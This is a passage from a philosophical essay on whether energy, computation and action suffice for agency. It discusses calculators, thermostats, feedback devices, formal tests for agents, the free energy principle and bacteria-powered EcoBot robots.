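Defenders of the mechanistic account disagree about what gives something a function. Some say a function must come from design or selection, while others let it depend on what a scientist is trying to explain. Piccinini holds that a mechanism has a function if it makes a stable contribution to the goals of organisms. On this view, a calculator computes only because it helps people reach their goals, so its computing cannot be what gives it goals of its own. The proteins that guide a bacterium may also compute, but they contribute to the goals of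 the cell they belong to.

Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that walls run WordStar, but would leave a deeper problem. In his view, physical properties alone don't make something a symbol. Somebody has to treat it as one, so a physical process is a computation only relative to an observer. If this is right, computation can't explain how observers came to exist.

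Chalmers's account answers part of this argument. Whether one part of a circuit would change if another did is a fact about the circuit, which would still hold if everyone forgot what the calculator was for. People do determine whether the display shows a price in pounds or a distance in miles. But Shagrir, another philosopher of computation, argues that even Chalmers's account lets one system implement several automata at once. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, each at a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If "high" stands for 1 and the other levels for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If "low" stands for 0 and the other levels for 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

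Both descriptions are true of the same circuit at the same time, and neither is arbitrary in the way the mapping of the rock was. Shagrir thinks cases like this undermine the claim that computation is enough for a mind, because if it were, one physical system might have two different minds. For an ordinary machine, it is usually obvious which computation matters, since its users care about only one.

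### Two conclusions about calculators

According to all these replies to Putnam, a calculator computes but a rock doesn't. Few people would call a calculator an agent, and of the main accounts of agency, only the broad textbook definition clearly includes it. Dennett's account gives little reason to include it, because assuming that a calculator wants correct answers doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its instruction manual.

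If the calculator is not an agent, then not every computation makes an agent. It does not follow that no computation could, although people often draw that conclusion. Burning is a chemical process that does not produce a living thing, but a bacterium is a combination of chemical processes and is alive. Similarly, we can learn little from a multiplication circuit about programs that are organised very differently.

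Functionalists think the right computation would be enough. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers defends this claim about minds. He argues that some kinds of computational structure would produce a mind in anything that had them, though not all computation does. A functionalist about agency can say the same. The calculator isn't an agent because nothing in it plays the role of a goal, a memory of past attempts or a picture of its surroundings. A program might be an agent if it had states that played these roles and controlled what the system did next.

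This reply gives no example of such a program and doesn't specify exactly which roles are needed. But defending the stronger conclusion requires an argument that covers every possible program, including ones that nobody has written.

### Simulated storms

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person produces answers that look fluent to people outside, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property of being about something that beliefs and desires have. Critics answered that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules and still understand nothing.

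If Searle is right, a program alone cannot have the beliefs and desires that Davidson requires for agency. This supports the stronger conclusion only on accounts that require such states. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent, although it doesn't understand anything.

In the same paper, Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, similarly notes that a computer can simulate a furnace without heating a house. He argues that cognition, too, has a causal structure that a computer can simulate but cannot have merely by running a program. By the same reasoning, a simulated agent would not really be acting.

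Yet some simulations produce the real thing. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really multiplies 17 by 24, and two people who play chess on a simulated board have really played chess. Whether a simulation is an instance of what it simulates depends on what that is. Simulated rain isn't rain because it isn't wet, but multiplication doesn't require any particular physical ingredients.

Chalmers explains the difference by asking whether a property survives when every part of a system is replaced by something else that interacts with the other parts in the same pattern. Digestion doesn't survive, because food must actually be broken down. He argues that mental properties do. If he is right, a detailed enough simulation of a mind would be a mind, even though a simulated stomach wouldn't digest food.

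So the argument from storms cannot settle the matter until we know whether agency is more like rain or multiplication, and the main accounts differ on this. On the functional account, agency is like multiplication, because only the roles of the states matter. On the organisational account, it is more like rain, at least for simple organisms. The cells that Egbert and colleagues simulated moved towards food, but the computer took in no food and was in no danger when the simulated cells ran short.

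Connecting a program to motors or a heater lets it affect its surroundings. If a simulated furnace switched on a real one, the house would get warm, but the heat would come from the real furnace. The connection adds thin action to computation, and may also matter to functionalists who think an agent's states must be connected to the things they are about. It would not satisfy Searle, who thinks a program lacks the right physical causes of intentionality.

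*Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) distinguishes between whether a machine can think and whether it could think just because it runs a program. Searle regarded the brain as a physical system that thinks, and allowed that other physical systems might have the same causal powers and so might also think. The same distinction applies to agency. Even if running a program is not enough to make a machine an agent, a machine that runs one might be an agent because of its other properties.

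### Deciding what is relevant

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) bases the stronger conclusion on biology. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, argues that algorithms and organisms face different kinds of problem. He borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every possible problem is already well defined, as in a game of chess. A chess program starts with a position, a list of legal moves and a rule for what counts as winning. Even if it can't find the best move in the time available, the goal is always clear.

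An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and nobody has listed the options. It must first settle which features of its surroundings are relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general:

1. An algorithm can solve a problem only within a defined set of possible solutions.
2. To define that set, something must first decide which features of the situation are relevant.
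3. If an algorithm makes this decision, it faces another problem, which needs its own defined set of possible solutions.
4. The same difficulty then arises for that problem, and so on without end.

Since even the simplest organisms cope with a large world, Jaeger concludes that they do something algorithms cannot. He thinks a robot's sensors don't help its software overcome this limit, because people have already decided how the sensors turn events into data. He meant the argument to cover language models too.

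Jaeger's example suggests a way to stop the regress. He says that a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins because it has evolved mechanisms that do so. In *E. coli* these include receptors that respond to some chemicals but not others. The cell inherits these receptors from ancestors that survived partly because they responded to useful things, so it doesn't have to work out which chemicals are relevant first. A designer could give a program an equally limited set of responses, which the program could also use without first working out what was relevant.

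Jaeger can answer that evolution produced the bacterium's receptors, whereas a person chose the program's. This difference is real, but it concerns where the responses came from, not whether an algorithm could produce them. An animal that learns is a better example for him, because it sometimes discovers that a feature it had always ignored matters. But he needs to show that no algorithm could carry out the process by which the animal does this. The regress doesn't show that, because if each decision about relevance required an earlier one, animals could never make one either.

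Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands give a more general reason for doubt in *Strange (mental) machines*. An organism has to respond consistently to its surroundings to stay alive. Consistent responses require a mechanism, and an algorithm is a formal description of how a mechanism gets from one step to the next. Any process that reliably lets an organism pick out what is relevant should therefore have an algorithmic description. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues accept that organisms may also use processes that no algorithm can describe, but nobody has shown that they do.

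Jaeger rejects the view that all physical processes are computations. Alan Turing devised his mathematical model of computing, the Turing machine, to capture how a person calculates by rote, not to describe physics. Jaeger argues that symbols must be about something, and that most physical processes contain no symbols, so they compute nothing even when people can compute approximations to them.

He is probably right about this, but the reply only requires physical processes to be computable, meaning that a program could work out what they will do. A program could predict a planet's motion even if the planet itself computes nothing. If a program could predict a bacterium's movements with errors no larger than the differences between one bacterium and another, the bacterium would have no way of coping with its surroundings that an algorithm couldn't reproduce.

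No one has proven that every physical mechanism is computable. Mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can solve certain problems, and some idealised models in physics contain such problems. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out that all these results rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. Jaeger also cites mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others that every simulation of a living system must be incomplete. If correct, these arguments would support him more directly than the regress does.

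But computability does not show that the program would be an agent. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands insist that being able to model a system computationally doesn't make the system a computer. Conversely, a program may predict everything a bacterium does without being an agent. To conclude that the program is an agent, one also needs the functionalist claim that the right organisation is enough for agency.

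Jaeger denies this because he thinks nothing can be relevant *to* an algorithm. A nutrient matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without it, but an algorithm has nothing at stake. This is the organisational account's idea of precariousness, and it doesn't depend on the regress.

Jaeger grants that a program can simulate self-production. Patterns that copy themselves have existed since the mathematician John von Neumann worked on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. But Jaeger argues that such programs lack a feature of living cells, in which the DNA and the enzymes that read it keep producing each other. The cell makes those enzymes using instructions from the DNA, whereas a computer program doesn't make the chip that runs it. Engineers deliberately keep program and chip separate so that one machine can run many programs.

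On the organisational account, this is a good reason to deny that today's programs are agents by themselves, but it leaves open whether something else that computes could be an agent. Jaeger himself describes what a different sort of machine would need, including hardware it builds according to its own goals, though he doubts that anyone will make one soon. Such a machine could compute, but computing alone would not make it an agent.

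### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

A program is an abstract set of instructions and needs no energy, but a physical system usually needs energy to run it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed for one common operation, erasing a bit of information.

Suppose that a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and that erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Before the erasure the memory has two equally likely states, so its entropy is *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Afterwards it has only one possible state and its entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain this much entropy by absorbing an amount of heat equal to *T* times the gain:

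*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 K, which is about 27 °C, this gives

*Q* ≥ (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

Living cells pay for much of their activity with ATP. Splitting one mole of it in a cell releases roughly 50 kilojoules of free energy, though the figure varies with conditions. Dividing by the number of molecules in a mole gives the energy from one molecule:

(50,000 J/mol) ÷ (6.02 × 10²³ per mol) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰ J

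The energy from one ATP molecule is about 29 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, so it could in principle provide enough energy to erase 29 bits. Cells and computers don't have to be nearly that efficient, and ordinary computer chips typically use thousands of times the minimum or more.

The bound applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. Multiplication usually erases some, because 408 could have come from 17 × 24 or from 12 × 34, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. But a machine can keep its inputs alongside the answer. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be carried out in reversible steps, which erase nothing. Such a machine could in principle use as little energy as one liked if it ran slowly enough, though it would need extra memory, and clearing that memory later could take energy. The bound also assumes that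 the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Resetting a bit whose value is already known need not take as much energy.

Landauer's bound links energy and computation, two of the three proposed ingredients of agency, because a machine that keeps erasing unpredictable bits must keep using energy. But the bound applies equally to bacteria and calculators, so it can't help us decide which of them are agents. It also doesn't specify where the energy comes from.

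### Who pays for the computing?

In *Emergence Explained*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott complains that his field treats programs as if they needed no energy to run: "Software does not have to pay its energy bill; the rest of nature does." A program can start a new thread, a series of instructions that runs alongside the others, without first obtaining the energy to run it. Abbott compares this to an animal that gains an unlimited internal supply of energy as soon as it touches any energy.

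His remark is less true of some software than of the programs he had in mind. A laptop's operating system measures the charge in the battery and slows the processor when it runs low. But a person still has to plug the laptop in, and if the battery runs out, the operating system will be intact when the power comes back. A calculator's program is likewise intact after ten years in a drawer without a battery.

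Jaeger emphasizes this contrast, noting that people can store an algorithm and reload it indefinitely, while an organism must spend energy to keep existing. Lenski's frozen bacteria are a difficult case for him because they last for years without doing anything and then start growing again. But the contrast holds at ordinary temperatures, where a bacterium that stops working in a warm flask soon begins to break down, while a calculator left on a desk does not.

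Something can be an agent even if it relies on others for energy. A hospital patient who gets all their nourishment from a drip can still decide to phone a friend. The patient's body uses some of the energy from the glucose to rebuild itself, which a calculator doesn't do with the energy from its battery. Abbott notes the same difference between natural systems and most machines, which usually last just as well when no energy is flowing through them.

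Getting energy without help doesn't seem to be enough either. Many pocket calculators have a small solar cell that converts room light into electricity. Such a calculator has available energy, computes, and acts in the thin sense, since it changes its surroundings by altering the display. It therefore meets all three conditions of the combined claim. Anyone who wants to keep the claim can accept the calculator as an agent, as the textbook definition does. Otherwise they must require more than available energy, perhaps that the machine seek out its own supply or use the energy to rebuild its parts.

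## The thermostat and other feedback devices

A solar calculator has usable energy, computes and changes its display, but the display has no effect on what the calculator does next unless somebody reads it and presses another key. By contrast, an electronic thermostat has a battery, a temperature sensor and a chip that compares the sensor's reading with the temperature set on the dial. If the room is too cold, the chip switches on a heater, which changes what the sensor measures next and therefore affects what the chip does next. Engineers call this a negative feedback loop because it shrinks the gap between the reading and the setting.

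Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the chip turns the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Without heat loss, the heater would warm the room by 4 degrees an hour. The room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outside, the loss is about 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 degrees an hour. With the heater on, the room warms by 2.5 degrees an hour and takes 24 minutes to get from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C. It then takes 40 minutes to cool back to 19.5 °C, so the heater runs for 24 minutes in every 64, or 37.5 per cent of the time. When it is −5 °C outside, the loss rises to 2.5 degrees an hour and the heater runs for 40 minutes in every 64, or 62.5 per cent of the time. The thermostat makes up for the colder weather without an outdoor sensor.

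A thermostat has energy, computes and acts in the thin sense, and it uses all three to keep the temperature steady. It also corrects for disturbances, as Frankfurt's account of purposive behaviour requires, but this doesn't settle whether the thermostat itself is guiding anything.

### Feedback and purpose

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They argued that scientists can speak of purpose without supposing that a future goal somehow causes present behaviour. A purposive system steers by a stream of signals about how far it is from the goal now. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, keeps correcting its course as the ship moves. They did not count a clock's behaviour as purposive because,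 although a clock serves its owner's purposes, its hands are not heading for any final state.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat can crouch waiting for a mouse at an empty hole, where there is no mouse to send it signals. A defender of the feedback account can answer that feedback only needs something inside the system to compare its input with, as the thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting. But then the goal depends on what the inner setting stands for, and feedback alone doesn't explain how a setting comes to stand for anything.

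Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, deny that feedback is enough for agency. One of their examples is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights swings outwards, and the arms that hold them partly close the steam valve. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor regulates itself but is not an agent, because the arms simply push on the valve. Nothing in the governor condenses many details into a summary that then controls the parts, as they require of an agent. An electronic thermostat might meet this requirement, since it reduces the motion of many air molecules to one number. But they also require a system to generate its own goals, and the thermostat's goal comes from whoever set the temperature.

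### A thermostat wired backwards

Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the heater comes on when the room is above 20 °C and goes off when it is below. In winter the room stays cold, and on a warm day it keeps getting hotter. The people in the room suffer, but the thermostat is in the same condition as before. It has failed by its owner's standard, and the same wiring would have been a success if the owner had wanted to find out how hot the room could get.

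The main reason for denying that thermostats are agents is that their goals are derived, so they are not themselves trying to do anything.

Some devices, however, are damaged when their feedback goes wrong. A computer's processor often controls the fan that cools it. If somebody reversed the fan control and disabled the emergency shutdown, the processor could overheat and destroy itself. So the objection can't simply be that feedback devices are never damaged by their own failures. On the organisational account, a bacterium has a norm of its own because it must rebuild itself to last. The processor still lacks one on this account, because it doesn't make or repair the parts that the cooling protects.

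Having an assigned goal does not always rule out agency. A gardener whose employer tells her to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C has the same assigned goal as a thermostat set to that temperature, but she is acting when she opens a window. She has reasons for doing as she was told, such as her wages, and she could refuse. To exclude the thermostat, one has to add that all its goals are assigned.

### Goals from natural selection

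Organisms did not choose their basic goals either. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Daniel Dennett imagined someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernation capsule. The robot must form its own plans to deal with dangers its designer can't foresee, but all its goals derive from the designer's wish to survive. Drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, Dennett argued that people are in the same position. If the robot's goals are unreal because it was built to serve something else, then human goals are unreal too.

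One reply is that a bacterium's goal of finding food isn't derived, because a derived goal needs someone to assign it and natural selection isn't a designer. This is true, but it doesn't show that the goal comes from the bacterium. Horibe and Suzuki describe how *E. coli* turns down some of the genes it uses for respiration when its surroundings get warmer, because warmth has usually been followed by a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response. A cell with the old response in the new conditions is rather like the thermostat with its wires swapped, and natural selection corrected the response over generations much as an electrician might correct the wiring.

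Unlike a thermostat, a cell is harmed by its own mistakes. But success doesn't always preserve a living thing either, since a honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies. The objection to counting thermostats as agents is weak if it is about where goals come from. It is stronger if it is about whether success helps keep the system itself in existence, though defenders of that version have to account for cases like the honeybee.

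### Dennett's treatment of the thermostat

In his own account, Dennett doesn't ask where a goal came from. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance relies on what the system was built or evolved to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without looking inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its situation, then expects it to act rationally on them.

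In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett applied the intentional stance to a thermostat, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. One can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and believes that turning on the boiler will help. But the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different sensors and switches. Nothing in it ties its states to rooms or heat in particular, so the supposed beliefs have hardly any content.

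Dennett then imagined gradually improving the thermostat. It could have several ways of measuring the temperature, a visual sensor for spotting shivering people, and enough geographical information to predict cold weather if it received data placing it in Winnipeg in December. Each addition ties the thermostat's states more closely to one kind of surroundings, so it would detect the change if somebody secretly moved it to a different job. Dennett thought that there was no precise point at which such a device would begin to have real beliefs, and that the difference between a thermostat and a person was one of degree.

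Critics object that Dennett's view makes agency depend on the observer. He answered that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs are real. Martians who could predict every particle in a person's body, but never thought of people as having beliefs, would miss the fact that a stockbroker could have placed the same order in many physically different ways, such as by phone or by letter. This reply gives much less support for calling an ordinary thermostat an agent, since anyone who knows its switching temperatures can predict everything it does without attributing beliefs to it.

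### Comparing "agent" with "device"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two groups of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the system's next output from its inputs and outputs so far. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. If both groups start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

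*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed behaviour, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses predicted its path better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses predicted its path better by a factor of about 940. They also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because few simple rules would have led it there at all. Neither group predicted 100 random steps well, and the calculated probability that the triangle was an agent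 was 0.08.

The thermostat is close to the borderline. Orseau and colleagues note that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In the most general version of their method, a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write down starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule and the goal each take 10 bits and that both predict every switch correctly:

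*P*(agent) = 2<sup>−10</sup> / (2<sup>−10</sup> + 2<sup>−10</sup>) = 1/2

Watching the thermostat for longer won't change the result, since both hypotheses go on making the same predictions.

Now suppose a more elaborate controller starts heating earlier on cold mornings and allows for sunshine and open doors. Its rule takes 30 bits, but the goal still takes only 10:

*P*(agent) = 2<sup>−10</sup> / (2<sup>−10</sup> + 2<sup>−30</sup>) ≈ 0.999999

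The controller is almost certainly an agent by this measure, yet its owner assigned its goal just as before. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. They call their test's result subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. The test measures how useful it is to think of a system as having a goal, so it can't show whether the goal is the system's own.

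### What if the heater cooled the room?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly, but it would not have done anything differently if the pipe had been wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions influenced the world differently.

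Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

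If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, the mouse will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn this. This change in its rule is evidence that the mouse is an agent.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the floor is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

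Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19.5 °C, the thermostat switches the machine on as usual, and the room gets colder. The machine stays on as the sensor reading drops to 19 °C and then 18 °C. The thermostat's output depends on the temperature, but its rule doesn't depend on what the output does, so it isn't an agent. If the designers had known about the change, however, they would have built the thermostat to switch the machine on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

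The test therefore supports the idea that the thermostat's goal is derived. But it supports the same conclusion about many organisms. A bacterium whose receptors respond to a chemical will keep swimming towards it even if the chemical has become harmful, unless the harm affects its swimming. In such cases, adaptation comes from natural selection. *Azospirillum brasilense*, which stops swimming towards a food when experimenters prevent it from using that food, comes closer to passing the test by itself.

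An engineer could also make a thermostat that passes. It would briefly switch on the machine it controls, check whether the room got warmer or cooler, and choose its rule accordingly. It would need only a little more memory than an ordinary thermostat and would have no more at stake. One could also describe it as following a single fixed rule that includes the check, and under that description it would not have changed its rule. Kenton and colleagues' method assumes that the researcher has already decided which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. That distinction is fairly natural for a mouse that learns over many trials, but for a simple device, how the researcher draws it can determine whether the device passes.

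### A definition from physics

The physicists Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel come close to claiming that energy, computation and action are enough. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, define a "causal agent" as a physical system with at least six features:

1. It is finite, occupies a limited region, and exchanges energy with its surroundings.
2. It can stay in a steady state far from equilibrium, using a low-entropy source of energy.
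3. It has sensors, whose states the outside world changes.
4. It has actuators, which change the outside world.
5. It has a memory for what it has sensed and done.
6. It has a learning system that can represent how its actions and sensations are correlated.

An ordinary thermostat cannot learn. Milburn and Shrapnel mention it as an example of a hard-wired reflex from measurement to action, but they assume that their causal agents can learn.

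In one example, a machine fires particles at a small hill of potential energy. Fast particles go over the hill and never return, while slow ones roll back. The machine starts by firing both kinds equally often and gets a reward whenever a particle comes back. It learns that slow particles return and begins to fire mostly those. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that the machine has learned a causal relation, which is a link between its records of what it did and its records of what it sensed.

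The learning can be very modest. Another of their machines has two actuators with two settings each, and a sensor that reads 0 or 1. The actuators have four combinations of settings, each of which could produce either reading, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A standard result in learning theory applies if the machine finds a rule that fits *N* trials, where

*N* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + ln 16)

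With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the rule will then be wrong in at most a fraction *ε* of future cases. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, 58 trials are enough.

Milburn and Shrapnel wanted to explain causation, so they left out much that matters for agency. They don't discuss how the machine gets its energy, how it maintains itself when its surroundings change, or whether somebody built it. They also reward it for returning particles without explaining why returning particles should be good for the machine. This is again the problem of derived goals, which learning doesn't remove.

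They acknowledge another gap, which the philosopher Huw Price pointed out to them. Their machines can learn by choosing actions at random, and it would be hard to claim that such actions are under the agent's control. They conclude that the model is too simple to explain volition. A functionalist could try to add what is missing, such as plans and preferences between outcomes, but that would mean the six features alone were not enough.

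### Agency as ignoring causes

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) argues that agency is a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them, and he doubts that it is a feature of the system itself. A gas heats up in the same way under compression whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives the air down a mountainside. A physicist interested only in the gas can treat either the person or the wind as an agent by starting the description there and leaving out what made them move.

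Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent. A meteorite is an external agent for someone who studies the Moon's surface and isn't interested in where meteorites come from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, whose workings we could reconstruct, and a thermostat would be one too. A person who decides whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

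He also offers a model of choosing. A hot body is in weak contact with *N* cooler ones and occasionally passes some heat to one of them, which stays warmer than the others for a while. Any of the *N* bodies could have received the heat, so the outcome provides log₂ *N* bits of information. The flow of heat raises the total entropy, and the information can't exceed this rise, so no choice is possible without a temperature difference.

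The model gives a reason why choosing requires free energy and affects the future rather than the past. But the hot body has no sensors, memory or goal, so "choosing" means only that one of several things happened. Rovelli's independent agents are closer to the ordinary idea of an agent, but whether something counts as one depends on what we can work out. If neuroscientists could fully reconstruct a person's decision, the person would no longer be an independent agent, although nothing about the decision would have changed. Dennett, by contrast, treats our ability to predict what people do from their beliefs and desires as evidence that they are agents.

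### A free energy that isn't fuel

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed the free energy principle, which covers organisms, brains and perhaps everything that lasts. It begins with the fact that a living thing spends most of its time in a small range of states. For example, a person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C, and someone whose temperature stayed at 25 °C would soon die.

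The surprisal of an observation is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its probability. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. To stay in its usual states, a system has to keep its surprisal low on average. Surprisal is often hard to calculate directly, so Friston uses a quantity called variational free energy:

variational free energy = surprisal + error of the system's estimate

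The second term measures how far the system's estimate of what causes its observations is from the best possible estimate. This term is never negative, so variational free energy is never less than surprisal. A system can lower its free energy by improving its estimate, which Friston identifies with perception, or by acting so that it observes something less surprising.

Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, measured here in bits, not joules. Its name comes from a similarity between its formula and one in thermodynamics, but it can't power anything, so a bacterium that minimises it still has to find food. Milburn and Shrapnel distinguish the two kinds of free energy in a footnote because their causal agents run on the thermodynamic kind.

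The principle applies easily to a thermostat. In a heated room, a reading of 12 °C is improbable, and switching on the heater brings back more probable readings. Horibe and Suzuki point out that researchers can describe even simple feedback systems as drawing statistical inferences in this way, but the model behind the inference belongs to the observer and needn't exist in the device.

### Pendulums and power grids

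A pushed pendulum swings for a while and comes to rest pointing straight down. Since it spends most of its time in that position, returning there lowers its surprisal. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle therefore can't be used to distinguish a pendulum from an organism, because it reduces both to things that stay stable when disturbed. William Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, had accepted this consequence decades earlier. He held that every machine "selects" a state as it comes to rest, and that organisms differ from pendulums only in how complicated their mechanisms are. Nave thinks that if this is all agency amounts to, either everything has it or nothing does.

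One reply is that organisms keep moving through a range of states rather than settling at a single point. Body temperature, for example, rises and falls over the day, and the mathematics of the principle has a separate term for such circulation. Nave answers that planets also move in cycles, as does water when it evaporates and falls as rain.

Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson have a better reply, which Nave also discusses. They distinguish systems that we can merely describe as if they inferred things from systems that minimise free energy with respect to future events and what would happen if they acted differently. A person planning a journey has a model of their future, unlike a pendulum. They proposed this distinction as a graded standard for consciousness, but it could also be used for agency.

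This standard does separate people from pendulums, but because it requires the ability to consider possible futures. Both people and pendulums minimise free energy. Surprisingly, the standard also makes the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, Nave's main example, more of an agent than a bacterium. The centre monitors millions of sensors to hold the voltage at 400 kilovolts, forecasts demand and bad weather, and can call on a hydroelectric power station in Wales before a shortage occurs.

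Nave does not accept that ranking, though a functionalist might. The control centre depends on the grid for electricity, so its own failures could eventually shut it down. But it would work again when the power returned, like a calculator with a flat battery, whereas a bacterium that had broken down for lack of energy would not.

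## Robots that gather their own energy

When a calculator's battery runs flat or a power cut shuts down a control centre, people have to restore the supply. In Bristol, Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish and their colleagues have built robots called EcoBots, whose fuel has included sugar, food waste and dead insects. They are a test of whether a machine comes closer to being an agent when it obtains its own energy.

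### How a robot can run on flies

EcoBots get their electricity from microbial fuel cells, in which living bacteria oxidise food and free electrons. In air, bacteria can pass these electrons to oxygen, but little oxygen reaches the bacteria in a fuel cell, so they pass the electrons to an electrode instead. The electrons then flow through a wire, where they can drive a motor, to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen. The bacteria keep some of the energy from the food, and the robot gets some of the rest.

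These cells can use many fuels, including wastewater and methane, but they deliver little power for their weight, as *Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* points out. An EcoBot therefore has to save up energy and move in bursts. Suppose, for illustration, that its cells supply 0.5 milliwatts and that a short movement takes 0.5 joules. The robot must then charge for

0.5 J ÷ 0.0005 W = 1,000 s

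or about 17 minutes before each movement.

*Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells* credits Wilkinson's Gastronome as the first robot to run on bacteria, but Gastronome also carried a bank of batteries. The later EcoBot-I had no batteries or solar cells. According to *Microbial fuel cells*, it ran on glucose, stored the energy in capacitors, and moved towards light whenever they were full. It needed added chemicals to carry electrons from the bacteria to the electrode. EcoBot-II, from 2005, did not need these chemicals and could use dead flies as food. It also measured the temperature and sent the readings by radio. A few flies could keep it going for days because it spent most of that time recharging.

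People still had to feed both robots. EcoBot-III had its own circulatory system, took in food, digested it and got rid of the waste, which is why the same review calls it the first self-sustaining robot of this kind. *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation* lists three obstacles to using such robots outdoors. They need liquid food rich in nutrients, they have little power, and stray bacteria or fungi can contaminate their fuel cells.

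In all these robots, the bacteria do the metabolising. An EcoBot meets the four requirements for using an energy source only because its bacteria have the right enzymes and transporters. Relying on bacteria doesn't disqualify it, since termites also rely on microbes to digest wood. But a termite's own cells use the products of that digestion to rebuild its body. An EcoBot's current runs its motors, pumps and electronics, and none of it goes to repairing parts such as a corroded electrode.

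The bacteria in EcoBot-III are nevertheless more than a power source, because they run the machinery that brings them food and would starve if it stopped. The robot and its bacteria depend on each other for as long as the hardware lasts.

### Robots that grow from modules

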